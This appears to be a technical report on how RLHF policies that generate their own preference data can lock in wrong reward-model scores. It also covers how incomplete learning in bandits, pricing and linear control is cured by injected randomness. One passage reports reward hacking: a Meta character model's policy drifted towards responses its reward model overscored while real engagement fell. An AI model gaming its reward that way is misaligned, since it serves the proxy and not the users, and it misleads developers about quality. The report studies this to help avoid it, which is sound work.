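# Injected randomness in a deployed policy and lock-in of the reward models trained on its outputs

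## How a deployed policy comes to train its own reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's choices between its outputs. It suits tasks where people can recognise a good answer more easily than they can define one, as Bai, Jones and colleagues argued in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). RLHF has two learned parts, a policy and a reward model. The policy, here usually a language model, gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. The reward model, which developers fit to the human choices, gives each response a score. Developers then train the policy towards high-scoring responses, and in many systems the newly trained policy writes the responses that people compare next. A wrong score can survive in this loop because, if the reward model scores a good response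 too low, the policy stops producing it and people can no longer choose it.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue and, for simplicity, that the policy can answer only with a list of facts or a short story. The policy samples two responses, in this case one of each, and a person picks the story. After collecting many such choices on many prompts, developers fit the reward model to them, adjust the policy so that high-scoring responses become more probable, and sample new pairs from the adjusted policy.

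*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the version of this recipe behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. There were 33,000 prompts for the reward model. Current recipes have more stages and more data, but the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) still treats this one as their foundation.

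To get from choices to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one response to another is the logistic function of their difference in reward:

P(story preferred to list) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(story) − r(list))))

If the story has a reward of 2 and the list a reward of 1, people choose the story 73 per cent of the time. Rewards of 12 and 11 give the same 73 per cent, so developers can infer only differences in reward from comparisons, not its absolute level. To fit the reward model, they look for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, by minimising the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ is the logistic function. If people chose the story in 73 comparisons out of 100, the fitted difference is log(73/27), or about 1. A response that appears in no comparison adds no term to this average, so its score depends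 entirely on how the reward model generalises from other responses.

Policy training maximises the reward model's score minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, the model as it stood before preference training. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the responses the policy writes, of the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference policy's. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, gave several reasons for the penalty, including that it keeps some randomness in the policy and keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid. For a fixed set of scores, the best policy under this objective gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the reference policy multiplied by exp(r/β), where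 r is the response's score.

Suppose the reference policy writes a list nine times in ten and a story once in ten, and the story scores 1 point higher. With β = 1, the trained policy writes stories 23 per cent of the time, and with β = 0.1, it writes them 99.96 per cent of the time. A small β therefore lets a modest difference in score move the policy far from the reference. Theoretical papers often use the inverse, η = 1/β, so a large η means a weak penalty. Interpreting either number requires knowing the scale of the rewards.

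Temperature is a separate setting, applied when the model generates text. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each candidate token it computes a number called a logit. The model divides the logits by the temperature T before turning them into probabilities, so a higher T makes the choice of token more random. Two tokens with logits of 2 and 0 have probabilities of 88 and 12 per cent at T = 1, 98 and 2 per cent at T = 0.5, and 73 and 27 per cent at T = 2. Changing the temperature doesn't change which token is more probable.

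Low temperatures tend to give better text, and Ziegler and colleagues used 0.7 for one set of tasks. Collecting comparisons favors higher temperatures, because a choice between two nearly identical responses gives the reward model almost no information. For the chat model in *Llama 2* (2023), Meta varied the temperature and drew the two responses from different variants of the model.

### When the comparisons come in

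The feedback loop forms only if developers collect comparisons more than once. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes offline, periodic and online regimes. Its experiments at Google DeepMind, which used a larger model in place of human raters, give a concrete size for each regime.

In offline collection, the starting model writes every pair of responses to be compared. Developers fit the reward model once and train the policy against it, and they collect no comparisons of the policy's new responses, however far it drifts. The reward model may be badly wrong about responses that the starting model seldom produces, but its errors did not make those responses scarce in the data, because the fitted model has no influence on a fixed log. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) includes this lack of influence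 in its formal definition of the offline setting.

Periodic collection works in rounds. Asghari and colleagues gathered 400 batches of 64 prompts, or 25,600 choices, from one policy. They then fitted a reward model to all the choices so far, trained a new policy and gathered the next 400 batches from it. Industry has mostly worked this way too. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic updated their models roughly once a week. For *Llama 2*, Meta collected comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive RLHF versions of the chat model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports six rounds.

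Online collection shortens the rounds until the policy and the reward model change almost continuously, in the DeepMind experiments after every batch of 64 prompts. Usage of the terms varies. Bai and colleagues called their weekly cycle "online", while *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) uses "iterative RLHF" only for large batches, to distinguish them from updates after every pair. For this report, the length of a round matters less than whether there is a second one, because the policy shapes the reward model's later training data in periodic and online collection but not in offline collection.

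Developers have good reason to collect more data as the policy changes, because it writes responses unlike those in the first data set, and a reward model can become inaccurate on them. *Llama 2* gives this as the reason for gathering new preferences from the latest model before each round of tuning. Bai and colleagues also worried that their reward models were unreliable at high scores because few high-scoring responses had been available to compare. New comparisons from the current policy add data on the responses it is now likely to write, but little or none on those it no longer tends to write.

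After a policy is deployed, its users' conversations and reactions can become training data for new reward models. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, reported how Meta took the model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger through 15 versions. After each release, the team filtered logged conversations, had annotators rank alternative responses, and trained new Bradley–Terry reward models, which it used to train the next version. It also trained models to predict user behaviour, such as continuing the conversation within ten minutes or giving a thumbs up. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), developers used such behaviour more directly. They trained a reward model to predict whether a response would receive a "love" reaction, then trained the language model to produce responses with high predictions. Reactions, like comparisons,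 can cover only responses that people have seen.

None of these loops is completely closed. Bai and colleagues noted that RLHF tends to reduce the policy's entropy, the spread of its probability over different responses, and that this would narrow the data. They partly countered it by showing raters responses from several snapshots of the model at once. For Llama 3, Meta took the two responses in each comparison from different models, and Nie and colleagues also used specially prompted rewrites as alternatives. Earlier comparisons often stay in the training set too. These measures let people see a wider range of responses, but snapshots trained against related reward models probably have many of the same omissions.

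### What counts as lock-in

Lock-in occurs when a wrong score persists because the policy that the score produces does not generate the data that would correct it. It is a case of what statisticians call incomplete learning, in which a learner's own choices never expose its error. Developers could test for lock-in by showing people the neglected response a few hundred times and refitting the reward model. If the score became correct, the error was lock-in. A score that stayed wrong would have a different cause, either that raters misjudge such responses or that the reward model cannot represent what raters like about them.

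In the example of the two answers about the sky, people would choose the story 73 per cent of the time, but the reference policy writes a list nine times in ten, so only about four of 22 sampled pairs contain a story and a list. The story has roughly a 6 per cent chance of losing exactly three of those four. If it does, the fitted difference in reward is log(1/3), about −1.1, when the true difference is +1. With β = 0.1, the next policy writes one story in about 530,000 responses. Nearly every later pair consists of two lists, which carry no information about stories, so refitting to the enlarged data set gives the same wrong difference. If all of the roughly 1.4 million comparisons Meta collected for Llama 2 had posed this choice under this policy, about five would have included a story.

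A real reward model has more information than this toy one, since it generalises across prompts. The example also shows why lock-in is a matter of degree in practice. The story's probability never reaches zero, so unlimited sampling would eventually expose the error, but a developer with a finite budget may never find it. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, call this reliance on the policy's own randomness "passive exploration" and warn that it is unlikely to discover the best behaviour when that behaviour has a low probability.

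Lock-in differs from reward hacking, in which the reward model scores bad responses too high and the policy moves towards them. If training continues, the score keeps rising while real quality stalls and then falls, which *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls reward overoptimisation. Version 12 of Meta's character model is a documented case. On user traffic, the reward model scored its responses above the previous version's 70.7 per cent of the time, well outside the usual range of 50 to 65 per cent. Yet in a live test, one of the two engagement measures was flat and the other fell by 2.9 per cent. Nie and colleagues could see the problem because the policy was producing many overscored responses. Collecting new comparisons at that point yields evidence against the error, at least where raters can tell that the responses are bad. In lock-in, the reward model scores a better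 response too low, and the error is harder to see because the policy no longer writes that response. Its score may stay wrong even while the reward model and the raters agree about everything the policy does write.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, drew much the same distinction by analysing which outputs gain probability when a policy trains against a fixed, imperfect reward. An output scored below the policy's initial average generally gains none, so a mistake in its score usually does no harm unless the output is actually the best available. Lock-in does its damage in that exceptional case. The harm is greater in a loop than in a single training run, because outputs the policy rarely produces are also mostly missing from the next reward model's training data.

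Loss of variety is better seen as a risk factor for lock-in than as lock-in itself, since it reduces the range of responses that people can compare. A policy that always gives the one best answer has no variety and no lock-in. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 responses per prompt from successive training stages of Olmo 3, an open model family, and measured how far the responses differed in meaning. In the line of models trained to reason step by step, 62 per cent of the base model's variety disappeared during supervised fine-tuning, when the model imitates example answers and no reward model is involved. Some narrowing is welcome, because wrong answers drop out. Varied wording does not protect against lock-in. On a story-writing task, the same models used more varied phrasing than the base model while their stories grew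 more alike in meaning.

*The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) uses the word in yet another way. It studies models trained on rewards computed from their own majority vote, so the reward comes directly from the model's samples, with no human comparisons to correct it.

An obvious remedy is injected randomness, which is random variation that developers deliberately add to the outputs from a source that does not depend on the current reward estimates. People would then occasionally see a response that the current scores played no part in choosing. Suppose the system drew one response in a hundred from the reference policy, which wrote a story about the sky one time in ten. Such stories would then appear at least once in about 1,000 responses, however badly the reward model scored them. This example is favorable because the reference policy already wrote these stories fairly often. It remains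 to be shown whether a small amount of randomness makes the reward estimate converge to the truth, and whether it does so within the number of comparisons that a developer can afford.

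## Why acting on the current best estimate can freeze a wrong one

Statisticians and economists studied this kind of loop long before language models. In the simplest version, a learner estimates how good each option is, acts as though the estimates were true, and updates them with the data its action produces. This is called certainty-equivalent choice, or greedy choice when there are finitely many options. The learner can settle on a wrong estimate even with only two options and accurate feedback.

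Suppose option A succeeds with probability 0.6 and option B with probability 0.5. The learner doesn't know these numbers. It tries each option once and then always takes the one with the higher average. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, A fails and B succeeds, which leaves A with an average of 0 and B with an average of 1. However often B fails later, its first success keeps its average above 0, so the learner never tries A again. The estimate for B converges to 0.5, which is correct, and the estimate for A stays at 0.

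The learner then averages 0.1 fewer successes per round, or about 100 fewer over 1,000 rounds. The risk of ending up on B is higher than 0.2, because A can also fall behind permanently after an opening tie. More initial trials reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. With ten trials of each option, the probability that A fails every time is about 1 in 10,000, and less extreme bad luck can also leave the learner on B.

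In the opposite case, which has probability 0.3, A succeeds and B fails. The learner then chooses A forever, and its estimate of B's success rate stays at zero. That estimate is off by 0.5, but the error does no harm because B is the worse option.

In *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control* (2017), Keskin and Zeevi credit the statistician Herbert Robbins with identifying the problem in 1952. They take the term "incomplete learning" from the economist Michael Rothschild, who used it in 1974 to describe how a learner that plans ahead may still never identify the best option.

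### A wrong belief that predicts correctly

In the two-option example, the error about A survives because the learner collects no more data on A. An error can also survive when every new observation bears on the quantity in question. Suppose an advertiser chooses a level of effort x and observes sales of

y = a\* + b\*x + noise

The advertiser knows that the relationship is a straight line but knows neither the baseline a\* nor the slope b\*, which is the effect of advertising. Its payoff is y − x²/2, so each additional unit of effort x subtracts more than the last. If the slope is b, the best choice is x = b. Certainty-equivalent choice therefore sets x equal to the current estimate of the slope.

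Let the true values be a\* = 1 and b\* = 2. The best action is x = 2, with an expected payoff of 5 − 2 = 3. Now suppose the advertiser believes that the baseline is 2 and the slope is 1. It chooses x = 1 and predicts sales of 2 + 1 = 3. True average sales at x = 1 are also 1 + 2 = 3, so the data give the advertiser no reason to change its mind, even though it attributes to the baseline some sales that the advertising produced. Its expected payoff is 2.5 per round, 0.5 less than the best action would give.

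Many other beliefs have the same property. For any slope b, a baseline of 1 + 2b − b² makes the prediction correct at the action the advertiser would choose:

| Believed slope, and so the action | Believed baseline | Predicted and actual average sales | Loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.75 | 4 | 0.125 |
| 2 (true) | 1 (true) | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | −2 | 7 | 0.5 |

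Economists call each of these pairs of belief and action a Berk–Nash equilibrium. The action is the best one given the belief, and no other belief open to the learner fits the data from that action better. The true belief and its best action also form such an equilibrium, but the true belief fits the data from the wrong action only as well as the wrong belief does. This is because average sales at a single value of x fix only one point on a graph, and infinitely many lines pass through that point.

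### Why the learner's own adjustments don't correct the error

A real advertiser wouldn't stay at exactly x = 1, because random variation in sales would keep changing its estimate of the slope, and each new estimate would change x. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, December 2026) proves that these small changes in x generally do not reveal the true line in the long run, although repeated observations at two different values of x are enough to identify a line.

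Their learner is Bayesian. It starts with a normal prior over the baseline and the slope, has the correct model of the noise, and updates its beliefs by the rules of probability. The proof tracks slope precision, the reciprocal of the variance of the learner's belief about the slope. Apart from a contribution from the prior, slope precision equals the accumulated variation in the learner's own actions:

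(x₁ − x̄)² + (x₂ − x̄)² + … + (xₜ − x̄)²

Here x̄ is the average action so far, with some weight on the prior. With noise of variance 1, each round adds approximately the squared gap between the new action and the earlier average to the slope precision. If the advertiser alternates between 0.9 and 1.1, each round adds about 0.01, so it takes about 10,000 rounds to bring the standard deviation of the advertiser's belief about the slope down to 0.1. Repeating the average action adds nothing, no matter how many rounds it is repeated. Kaji and colleagues showed that the learner finds the truth if and only if slope precision grows without limit. If precision levels off, the estimate converges to a wrong slope with probability one.

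Whether it levels off depends on how the gap evolves. Call the gap D and slope precision V. When sales differ from the prediction by ε, the estimate of the slope moves by about εD/V. The advertiser sets x equal to that estimate, so its action moves by the same amount, and the next gap is approximately

D × (1 + ε/V)

Each round therefore multiplies the gap by a random factor that averages 1. Repeatedly multiplying a number by such factors tends to shrink it. For example, a number that rises by 50 per cent and then falls by 50 per cent ends at 75 per cent of its original value. At V = 10, the typical gap shrinks by about half a per cent a round. A smaller gap gives less information about the slope, so the revision is smaller and the next action changes less.

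This pull weakens as V grows, so it's not obvious that precision must level off. If the gap shrank slowly enough, V could keep rising and weaken the pull further. Most of the proof is devoted to ruling this out.

The theorem covers many rules besides x = b, including rules of thumb that optimise nothing. It has two main conditions:

- **Smoothness.** When the learner is nearly certain, its action must be a smooth function of its belief. Formally, the function has continuous first derivatives that are locally Lipschitz, meaning that they don't change arbitrarily fast.
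- **Transversality.** The action must respond to changes in belief that the current data can't detect. At x = 1, a baseline of 2 with a slope of 1 and a baseline of 1 with a slope of 2 both predict sales of 3, yet the advertiser would choose 1 under one belief and 2 under the other. If h(a, b) is the action of a learner certain of a and b, the condition is ∂h/∂b ≠ h × ∂h/∂a. For the advertiser the left side is 1 and the right side is 0.

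Where both conditions hold, the probability of complete learning is zero under every normal prior. For almost every true baseline and slope, the estimate of the slope converges to a wrong value with probability one. Learning also fails when the rule stays at a fixed limit, such as a spending cap, because the action then stops varying. A learner that knows its own rule can predict these failures, but it still won't learn the true values by following the rule.

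Responding to beliefs hinders learning because it makes the factor 1 + ε/V random, and this randomness shrinks the gap.

Kaji and colleagues simulated 2,000 advertisers with a true baseline and slope of 10. All had the same prior, centred on the true values, and differed only in the random part of their sales. After 5,000 rounds, their estimates had essentially stopped moving and lay close to the curve of Berk–Nash equilibria; 56 per cent of the advertisers overestimated the baseline and 44 per cent underestimated it.

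The theorem shows that the final estimate is wrong, but not by how much. The advertiser's loss per round is half the square of the error in the slope, so for an error of 0.1 the loss is only 0.005. A companion result shows that larger errors can also persist, such as the belief in a baseline of 2 and a slope of 1. If the learner starts close enough to a wrong equilibrium and is confident enough, it stays nearby with a probability as close to one as desired. Some error is therefore almost certain under these rules, but a large one requires a misleading prior or misleading early data.

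The setting is also narrow, with one numerical action, a linear response to it, and no data from elsewhere. The belief alone determines the action, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to a language model that samples its responses. It is mainly useful here as a proof that learning can fail even with a correct model, unlimited data and constant small adjustments.

### Would a more patient learner do better?

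The advertiser considers only the next payoff, so short-sightedness is a plausible reason its wrong estimate persists. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II*, replaced the advertiser with a learner that maximises the discounted sum of all its future payoffs. This learner will accept a lower payoff now if the resulting data are worth it.

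Even when the learner values future payoffs, wrong equilibria can persist for every discount factor below one, and the learner ends up with a wrong estimate of the slope wherever certain regularity conditions hold. When the learner is confident in its belief, a small departure from the apparently best action lowers the payoff in proportion to the square of the departure, and the information gained is worth an amount of the same order. As the belief becomes more precise, further information becomes less valuable, until it is worth less than the payoff lost by varying actions enough to learn. Only an infinitely patient learner has reason to continue until it knows the truth.

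Incomplete learning can therefore be the right choice for a learner that discounts the future, even when stopping experimentation is known to leave its estimate wrong. For a developer, the relevant quantity is the size of the remaining loss, and the optimal policy does not guarantee a consistent estimate.

### Models that differ only where the learner doesn't look

*Adaptive control of Markov chains, I* (Borkar and Varaiya, 1979) studies this problem in a system whose transition probabilities depend on an unknown parameter. At each step, a controller computes the most likely value of the parameter and applies the control law designed for that value. The paper shows that the estimate converges to a value that predicts the system correctly under the control law designed for it, but may predict wrongly under every other control law, including the best one.

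Petr Mandl showed in 1974 that the estimate converges to the truth if any two candidate models make different predictions for every state and every action. *Optimistic World Models* (Mete, Sheikh and colleagues, 2026) calls this condition highly restrictive and notes that even simple choices between separate options violate it. In the example with A and B, two models that differ only in A's success rate make identical predictions about B. Mete and colleagues see the same structure in current reinforcement-learning agents such as DreamerV3, which learn a model of their environment and train a policy inside it.

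They also infer from Borkar and Varaiya's result that the surviving errors are biased in one direction. The final model is right about the value of the policy the learner follows, and that value can't exceed the best attainable one, so the learner never overestimates how well it could do. The learner stuck on B estimates the best available success rate at 0.5, when it is 0.6. The advertiser with a believed slope of 1 estimates the best payoff at 2.5, when it is 3. Even the advertiser that overestimates the slope at 3 arrives at 2.5, because its baseline is too low. An overoptimistic model, by contrast, leads the learner to try the action it overrates, where new data can expose the error. The same asymmetry separates lock-in, which preserves underestimates, from reward hacking, which exploits overestimates.

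A wrong estimate can freeze even without bad luck. *Exploration-exploitation trade-off for continuous-time episodic reinforcement learning with linear-convex models* (Szpruch, Treetanthiploet and Zhang, 2021) gives an example in which a controller steers a system with two controls of unknown effect. The best use of each control is proportional to its effect. If the controller starts by estimating the second control's effect as zero, it never uses that control, so the estimate stays at zero in every later episode.

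A seller learning how to price a product can drift into the same trap from a reasonable starting belief. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) describes a seller who offers a product to one customer at a time and knows that the probability of a sale at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. The best price is 0.78 in the steeper case and 1.33 in the flatter one. At a price of 1, both formulas give a probability of 0.5, so the customer's decision at that price gives no information about which formula is right. Harrison and colleagues call this the uninformative price.

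A seller who gives the flatter demand formula a probability of two-thirds maximises expected revenue from the next customer by charging 1. The seller learns nothing from that sale, so charges every later customer 1 too. Sellers with other beliefs can also converge to this point. With linear demand, their beliefs may approach two-thirds but never jump past it. According to a formula derived by Harrison and colleagues, a seller who starts at even odds is certain to converge to the uninformative price if the flatter case is true, and has a 0.5 probability of doing so if the steeper case is true. Three in four such sellers therefore never learn which demand formula applies. They lose about 6 per cent of the best possible revenue in the flatter case and 8 per cent in the steeper one, so their regret grows in proportion to the number of customers.

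Real sellers have more than two demand curves to consider. *Simultaneously Learning and Optimizing Using Controlled Variance Pricing* (den Boer and Zwart, 2014) considers a seller facing a linear demand curve whose intercept and slope are both unknown. The seller fits the curve to all past sales and charges the price that would be best if the fit were correct. Den Boer and Zwart proved that this price has a positive probability of not converging to the best one. Their proof relies on an extreme case where the seller charges the highest allowed price from the third period onwards. They noted that this probability may be tiny, and that a manager who saw this happen would raise the limit. Their simulations suggested a more general failure, in which the price settles inside the allowed range and is wrong with probability one. Kaji and colleagues have since proved such a result for a Bayesian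 seller with a normal prior.

Keskin and Zeevi had already shown that the underlying cause is the cycle of estimating and acting, not limits on the allowed range. In their model, this cycle has a fixed point at which the response carries no information about the unknown parameter. The cycle moves nearby estimates towards this point, so estimates converge to it with positive probability.

### When certainty-equivalent choice does learn

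Certainty-equivalent choice can still work. In a second example from Harrison and colleagues, the two possible demand curves are S-shaped and cross at a price of 0.95. The seller never charges that price, because the price that maximises expected revenue jumps from 0.87 to 3.12 as the probability of the second curve rises past 0.54. The curves therefore differ at every price the seller charges, and the seller's belief converges to the truth exponentially fast. Mandl's condition requires the candidate models to differ for every action, but in this example it is enough that they differ by at least some fixed amount for the actions the learner takes.

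The theorem of Kaji and colleagues doesn't cover this seller, who has only two candidate curves to tell apart, because their learner has a normal prior over every possible baseline and slope. In their setting, the rules they single out as escaping the theorem violate transversality. These rules choose the action whose predicted outcome equals a fixed target y°, so x = (y° − a)/b, where a is the believed baseline and b the believed slope. If the advertiser wanted sales of exactly 3, it would choose x = 1 whether it believed in a baseline of 2 and slope of 1 or in the true values of 1 and 2. A change in belief that leaves the prediction at the current action unchanged also leaves the action unchanged, so the mechanism that shrinks the gap disappears. For a target of zero and a prior concentrated around a true baseline of 0 and slope of 1, Kaji and colleagues proved that the learner learns completely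 with probability close to one. Its adjustments still die out, but slowly enough for the information from them to grow without limit.

Wrong beliefs do less harm when the learner is aiming for a known target. Den Boer and Zwart observed that if the learner correctly predicts that an action will hit the target, that action is the right one. In pricing, the revenue-maximising level of demand is unknown, so a wrong belief that fits the data leads to a wrong price. Reward maximisation is similar because the learner doesn't know in advance how good the best response is.

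A learner that aims at a target can still converge to the wrong action. Lai and Robbins showed in 1982 that this can happen with positive probability when the learner estimates the line by least squares and chooses from a limited range of actions. Chen and Hu later proved that a Bayesian version does learn.

Keskin and Zeevi let the environment's unknown parameter vary over time and found that fluctuations alone do not prevent incomplete learning. The parameter has to drift away from the uninformative point faster than a critical rate. They also proved that a learner can avoid incomplete learning without deliberate experiments by fitting its estimate only to a recent window of data and adapting the window's length as it goes. A short window makes the estimate noisier, so the actions keep varying. Small perturbations of the actions also work, even though parameter fluctuations of similar size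 do not, and injected randomness supplies such perturbations directly.

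## How added randomness restores learning, and what it costs

The learner stuck on option B can recover if it occasionally tries option A. Under ε-greedy choice, the learner picks an option at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the option with the higher average. If ε is 2 per cent, each option gets a random trial in 1 per cent of rounds, however low its average is. Over 10,000 rounds, option A gets about 100 trials.

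Recovery usually takes far fewer rounds. Suppose A has failed in its only trial and B's average has settled at 0.5. The learner returns to A once A's successes outnumber its failures. A starts with one failure and no successes, so it needs two more successes than failures in later trials. It succeeds 60 per cent of the time, so each trial adds 0.2 to that margin on average, and A needs about ten random trials, or about 1,000 rounds. A may fall behind again later, but further random trials will bring it back.

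Once the learner has settled on A, it still draws B at random in 1 per cent of rounds and loses 0.1 each time, an average of 0.001 a round. The learner frozen on B loses 0.1 every round, a hundred times as much.

### Constant and falling rates

The added randomness loses an average of 0.001 successes every round. Over a million rounds, that adds up to 1,000 lost successes, nearly all of them after the learner has identified the better option. Regret, the total loss compared with always taking the best option, therefore grows in proportion to the number of rounds, as it does for the frozen learner, but more slowly.

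The learner can avoid this by lowering ε over time. The reward lost per round vanishes only if ε approaches zero, but ε must fall slowly enough that its values over all rounds add up to infinity. If the sum is finite, the random trials eventually stop for good, and the learner then makes only greedy choices and can freeze. With ε = 1/t² in round t, for example, the expected number of random trials of A over infinitely many rounds is only 0.8.

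With ε = 1/√t, A gets about 100 random trials in the first 10,000 rounds, as many as under the constant rate of 2 per cent, so the two schedules differ little for a system that will run only that long. After a million rounds, a learner that prefers A has drawn B at random about 1,000 times, for a loss of 100, compared with a loss of 1,000 under the constant rate.

### Small experiments in the linear case

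The advertiser can choose any level of effort, so it can experiment with small changes, which reduce its payoff only slightly. Suppose that in round t it adds random noise to the effort it would otherwise choose. The noise has mean zero and variance σ² and doesn't depend on anything that has happened so far.

Each round increases the precision of the advertiser's slope estimate by about the squared gap between the new action and the average of earlier actions. Adding independent noise with variance σ² to the action raises the expected squared gap by σ², whatever the advertiser believes and even if the advertiser's own adjustments shrink to zero. Precision therefore grows at least as fast, on average, as the sum of the noise variances over the rounds. If that sum is infinite, precision grows without limit and the advertiser learns the true slope.

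This argument applies to a Bayesian learner. For a learner that fits the line by least squares, den Boer and Zwart rely on a 1982 theorem by Lai and Wei. Its condition is slightly stronger, because the accumulated variation must grow faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds. Noise of variance 1/t satisfies the Bayesian condition but not this one.

The advertiser's payoff falls by half the squared distance between its action and the best action, so the noise lowers the payoff by σ²/2 a round on average. The squared error remaining in the slope averages about 1/V, where V is the slope precision, and lowers the payoff by about another 1/(2V) a round.

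Now let σ² = c/√t, where c is a constant. The variances up to round t add up to about 2c√t, so V is about 2c√t. In round t the noise costs c/(2√t) and the estimation error costs 1/(4c√t). Because 1/√t summed over T rounds is about 2√T,

total loss ≈ √T × (c + 1/(2c))

Raising c loses more payoff to noise but corrects the estimate sooner. The total loss is smallest at c = 1/√2, where the two losses are equal. Over 10,000 rounds, that loss is about 141, compared with 5,000 for an advertiser whose believed slope stays at 1. By the last round, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.08, about the same as the remaining error in the estimated slope.

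The same method gives approximate losses for other schedules:

| Variance of the noise in round t | Loss over 10,000 rounds | Loss over 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No noise, frozen at a slope of 1 | 5,000 | 500,000 |
| 0.1 in every round | 550 | 50,000 |
| 0.71/√t | 141 | 1,414 |
| 1/t | 600 | 38,000 |

Noise of variance 1/t causes almost no loss directly, but it leaves the advertiser with a poor estimate for so long that, over a million rounds, it performs nearly as badly as constant noise. The condition for eventual learning is therefore much weaker than the condition for learning without large losses.

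This calculation is heuristic because it replaces random sums with their averages and omits both the prior and the information from the advertiser's own adjustments. The best c also depends on how noisy sales are, which a real advertiser would have to estimate. However, the √T growth rate has been proved for closely related problems.

### Rules that force prices to vary

The seller in the earlier example faces a linear demand curve with an unknown intercept and slope. Keskin and Zeevi (2014) proved in *Dynamic Pricing with an Unknown Demand Model* that the worst-case regret of any pricing rule is at least of order √T. The seller can't learn from sales at the best price that it is the best price, and so has to charge other prices to find out. The information gained and the revenue lost both depend on the squared distance from the best price.

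Let R be the sum of those squared distances so far. When R is small, the seller has lost very little but also knows too little to avoid further losses. The squared distance between the seller's next price and the best one will typically be of order 1/R. R therefore grows by at least about 1/R each round and reaches order √T after T rounds.

Keskin and Zeevi also gave two conditions under which a rule comes close to this limit. After t rounds, the squared deviations of prices from their average must sum to at least a multiple of √t, and the squared differences between the prices charged and the prices that looked best must sum to at most a multiple of √t. Any rule that satisfies both has regret of at most order √T log T. Certainty-equivalent pricing can fail the first condition. A seller who tests prices on a constant fraction of customers fails the second and has regret that grows in proportion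 to T.

Den Boer and Zwart had designed a rule of this kind, called controlled variance pricing. The seller charges the price that looks best unless it lies in a "taboo interval" around the average of past prices, in which case the seller charges the best-looking price outside it. The interval shrinks slowly enough to keep the total squared variation in prices above a multiple of t^α, where the seller chooses α. Den Boer and Zwart proved that the estimates converge to the truth when α is above 1/2, and that regret is at most of order T^α + T^(1−α) log T. The first term comes from avoiding the taboo interval, and the second comes from estimation error. Setting α just above 1/2 brings regret close to √T.

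The two families of rules that Keskin and Zeevi constructed are modifications of greedy least squares, which is certainty-equivalent pricing with a least-squares fit:

- In the constrained version, the price has to differ from the past average by at least κt^(−1/4), where κ is a constant. If the preferred price is closer than that, the seller moves it out to this distance. With κ = 0.1, the minimum distance is 0.01 by the 10,000th customer.
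- In the version with deterministic testing, the seller fixes two test prices in advance and charges each of them to about κ√t of the first t customers. With κ = 1, that means 200 tests among the first 10,000 customers.

In simulations of the constrained version, regret grew like √T when the seller's required price variation grew like √t. Regret grew faster when the required variation was smaller, at about T^0.64 for t^(1/4) and T^0.80 for log t, and also when it was larger, at about T^0.70 for t^(3/4).

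None of these rules uses randomness. Past prices and sales, together with a fixed schedule, determine every adjustment. When the seller's model is correct, the prices have to vary, but it doesn't matter whether the variation is random.

With several products, the direction of the variation also matters. A seller who always raises and lowers all prices together learns how demand responds to that joint change, but not how it responds to each price. Keskin and Zeevi therefore required the price changes in each block of rounds to be at right angles to one another, so that together they cover every direction.

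### Added noise in linear control

Engineers have studied the same problem in systems with a changing state. In the standard version, the linear quadratic regulator, the next state is a linear function of the current state and the control input, plus noise. The controller is designed to keep a quadratic cost low, and the best one sets the input to a fixed multiple of the state.

That fixed multiple also prevents learning. Suppose the next state is 0.5 times the current state plus 1 times the input, and the controller sets the input to −0.3 times the current state. The next state is then 0.2 times the current one, apart from noise. A system with coefficients of 0.8 and 2 would behave identically under this controller, since 0.8 − 0.6 is also 0.2. No amount of data from this controller can distinguish the two systems, yet in general they have different best controllers. Tsiamis, Ziemann and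 colleagues (2022) use this argument in *Statistical Learning Theory for Control* to explain why exploration is needed.

The usual remedy is to act on the current estimate and add random noise to the input. The best amount of noise depends on how much loss estimation errors cause. Dean and colleagues had earlier analyzed a cautious controller, for which the guaranteed bound on the extra loss was proportional to the estimation error. They let the variance of the noise fall as t^(−1/3) and obtained regret of order T^(2/3). Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, showed that for the certainty-equivalent controller the extra loss is proportional to the square of the error, once the error is small. Small errors then add much less loss, so less noise is enough. With noise of variance σ², regret over T rounds is roughly of order 1/σ² + Tσ²,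 which is smallest when σ² is of order 1/√T. This balance, the same as in the advertiser's case, gives regret of order √T, apart from logarithmic factors. For T = 10,000, √T is 100 and T^(2/3) is about 460.

Simchowitz and Foster (2020) showed in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* that acting on the current estimate with added noise achieves the best possible regret, up to logarithmic factors. For a system with d_x state variables and d_u control inputs, that regret is of order √(d_u² d_x T) over T time steps, so it grows roughly in proportion to the number of inputs. This result rules out logarithmic regret, which some researchers had conjectured a better algorithm could reach because the cost function is so well behaved.

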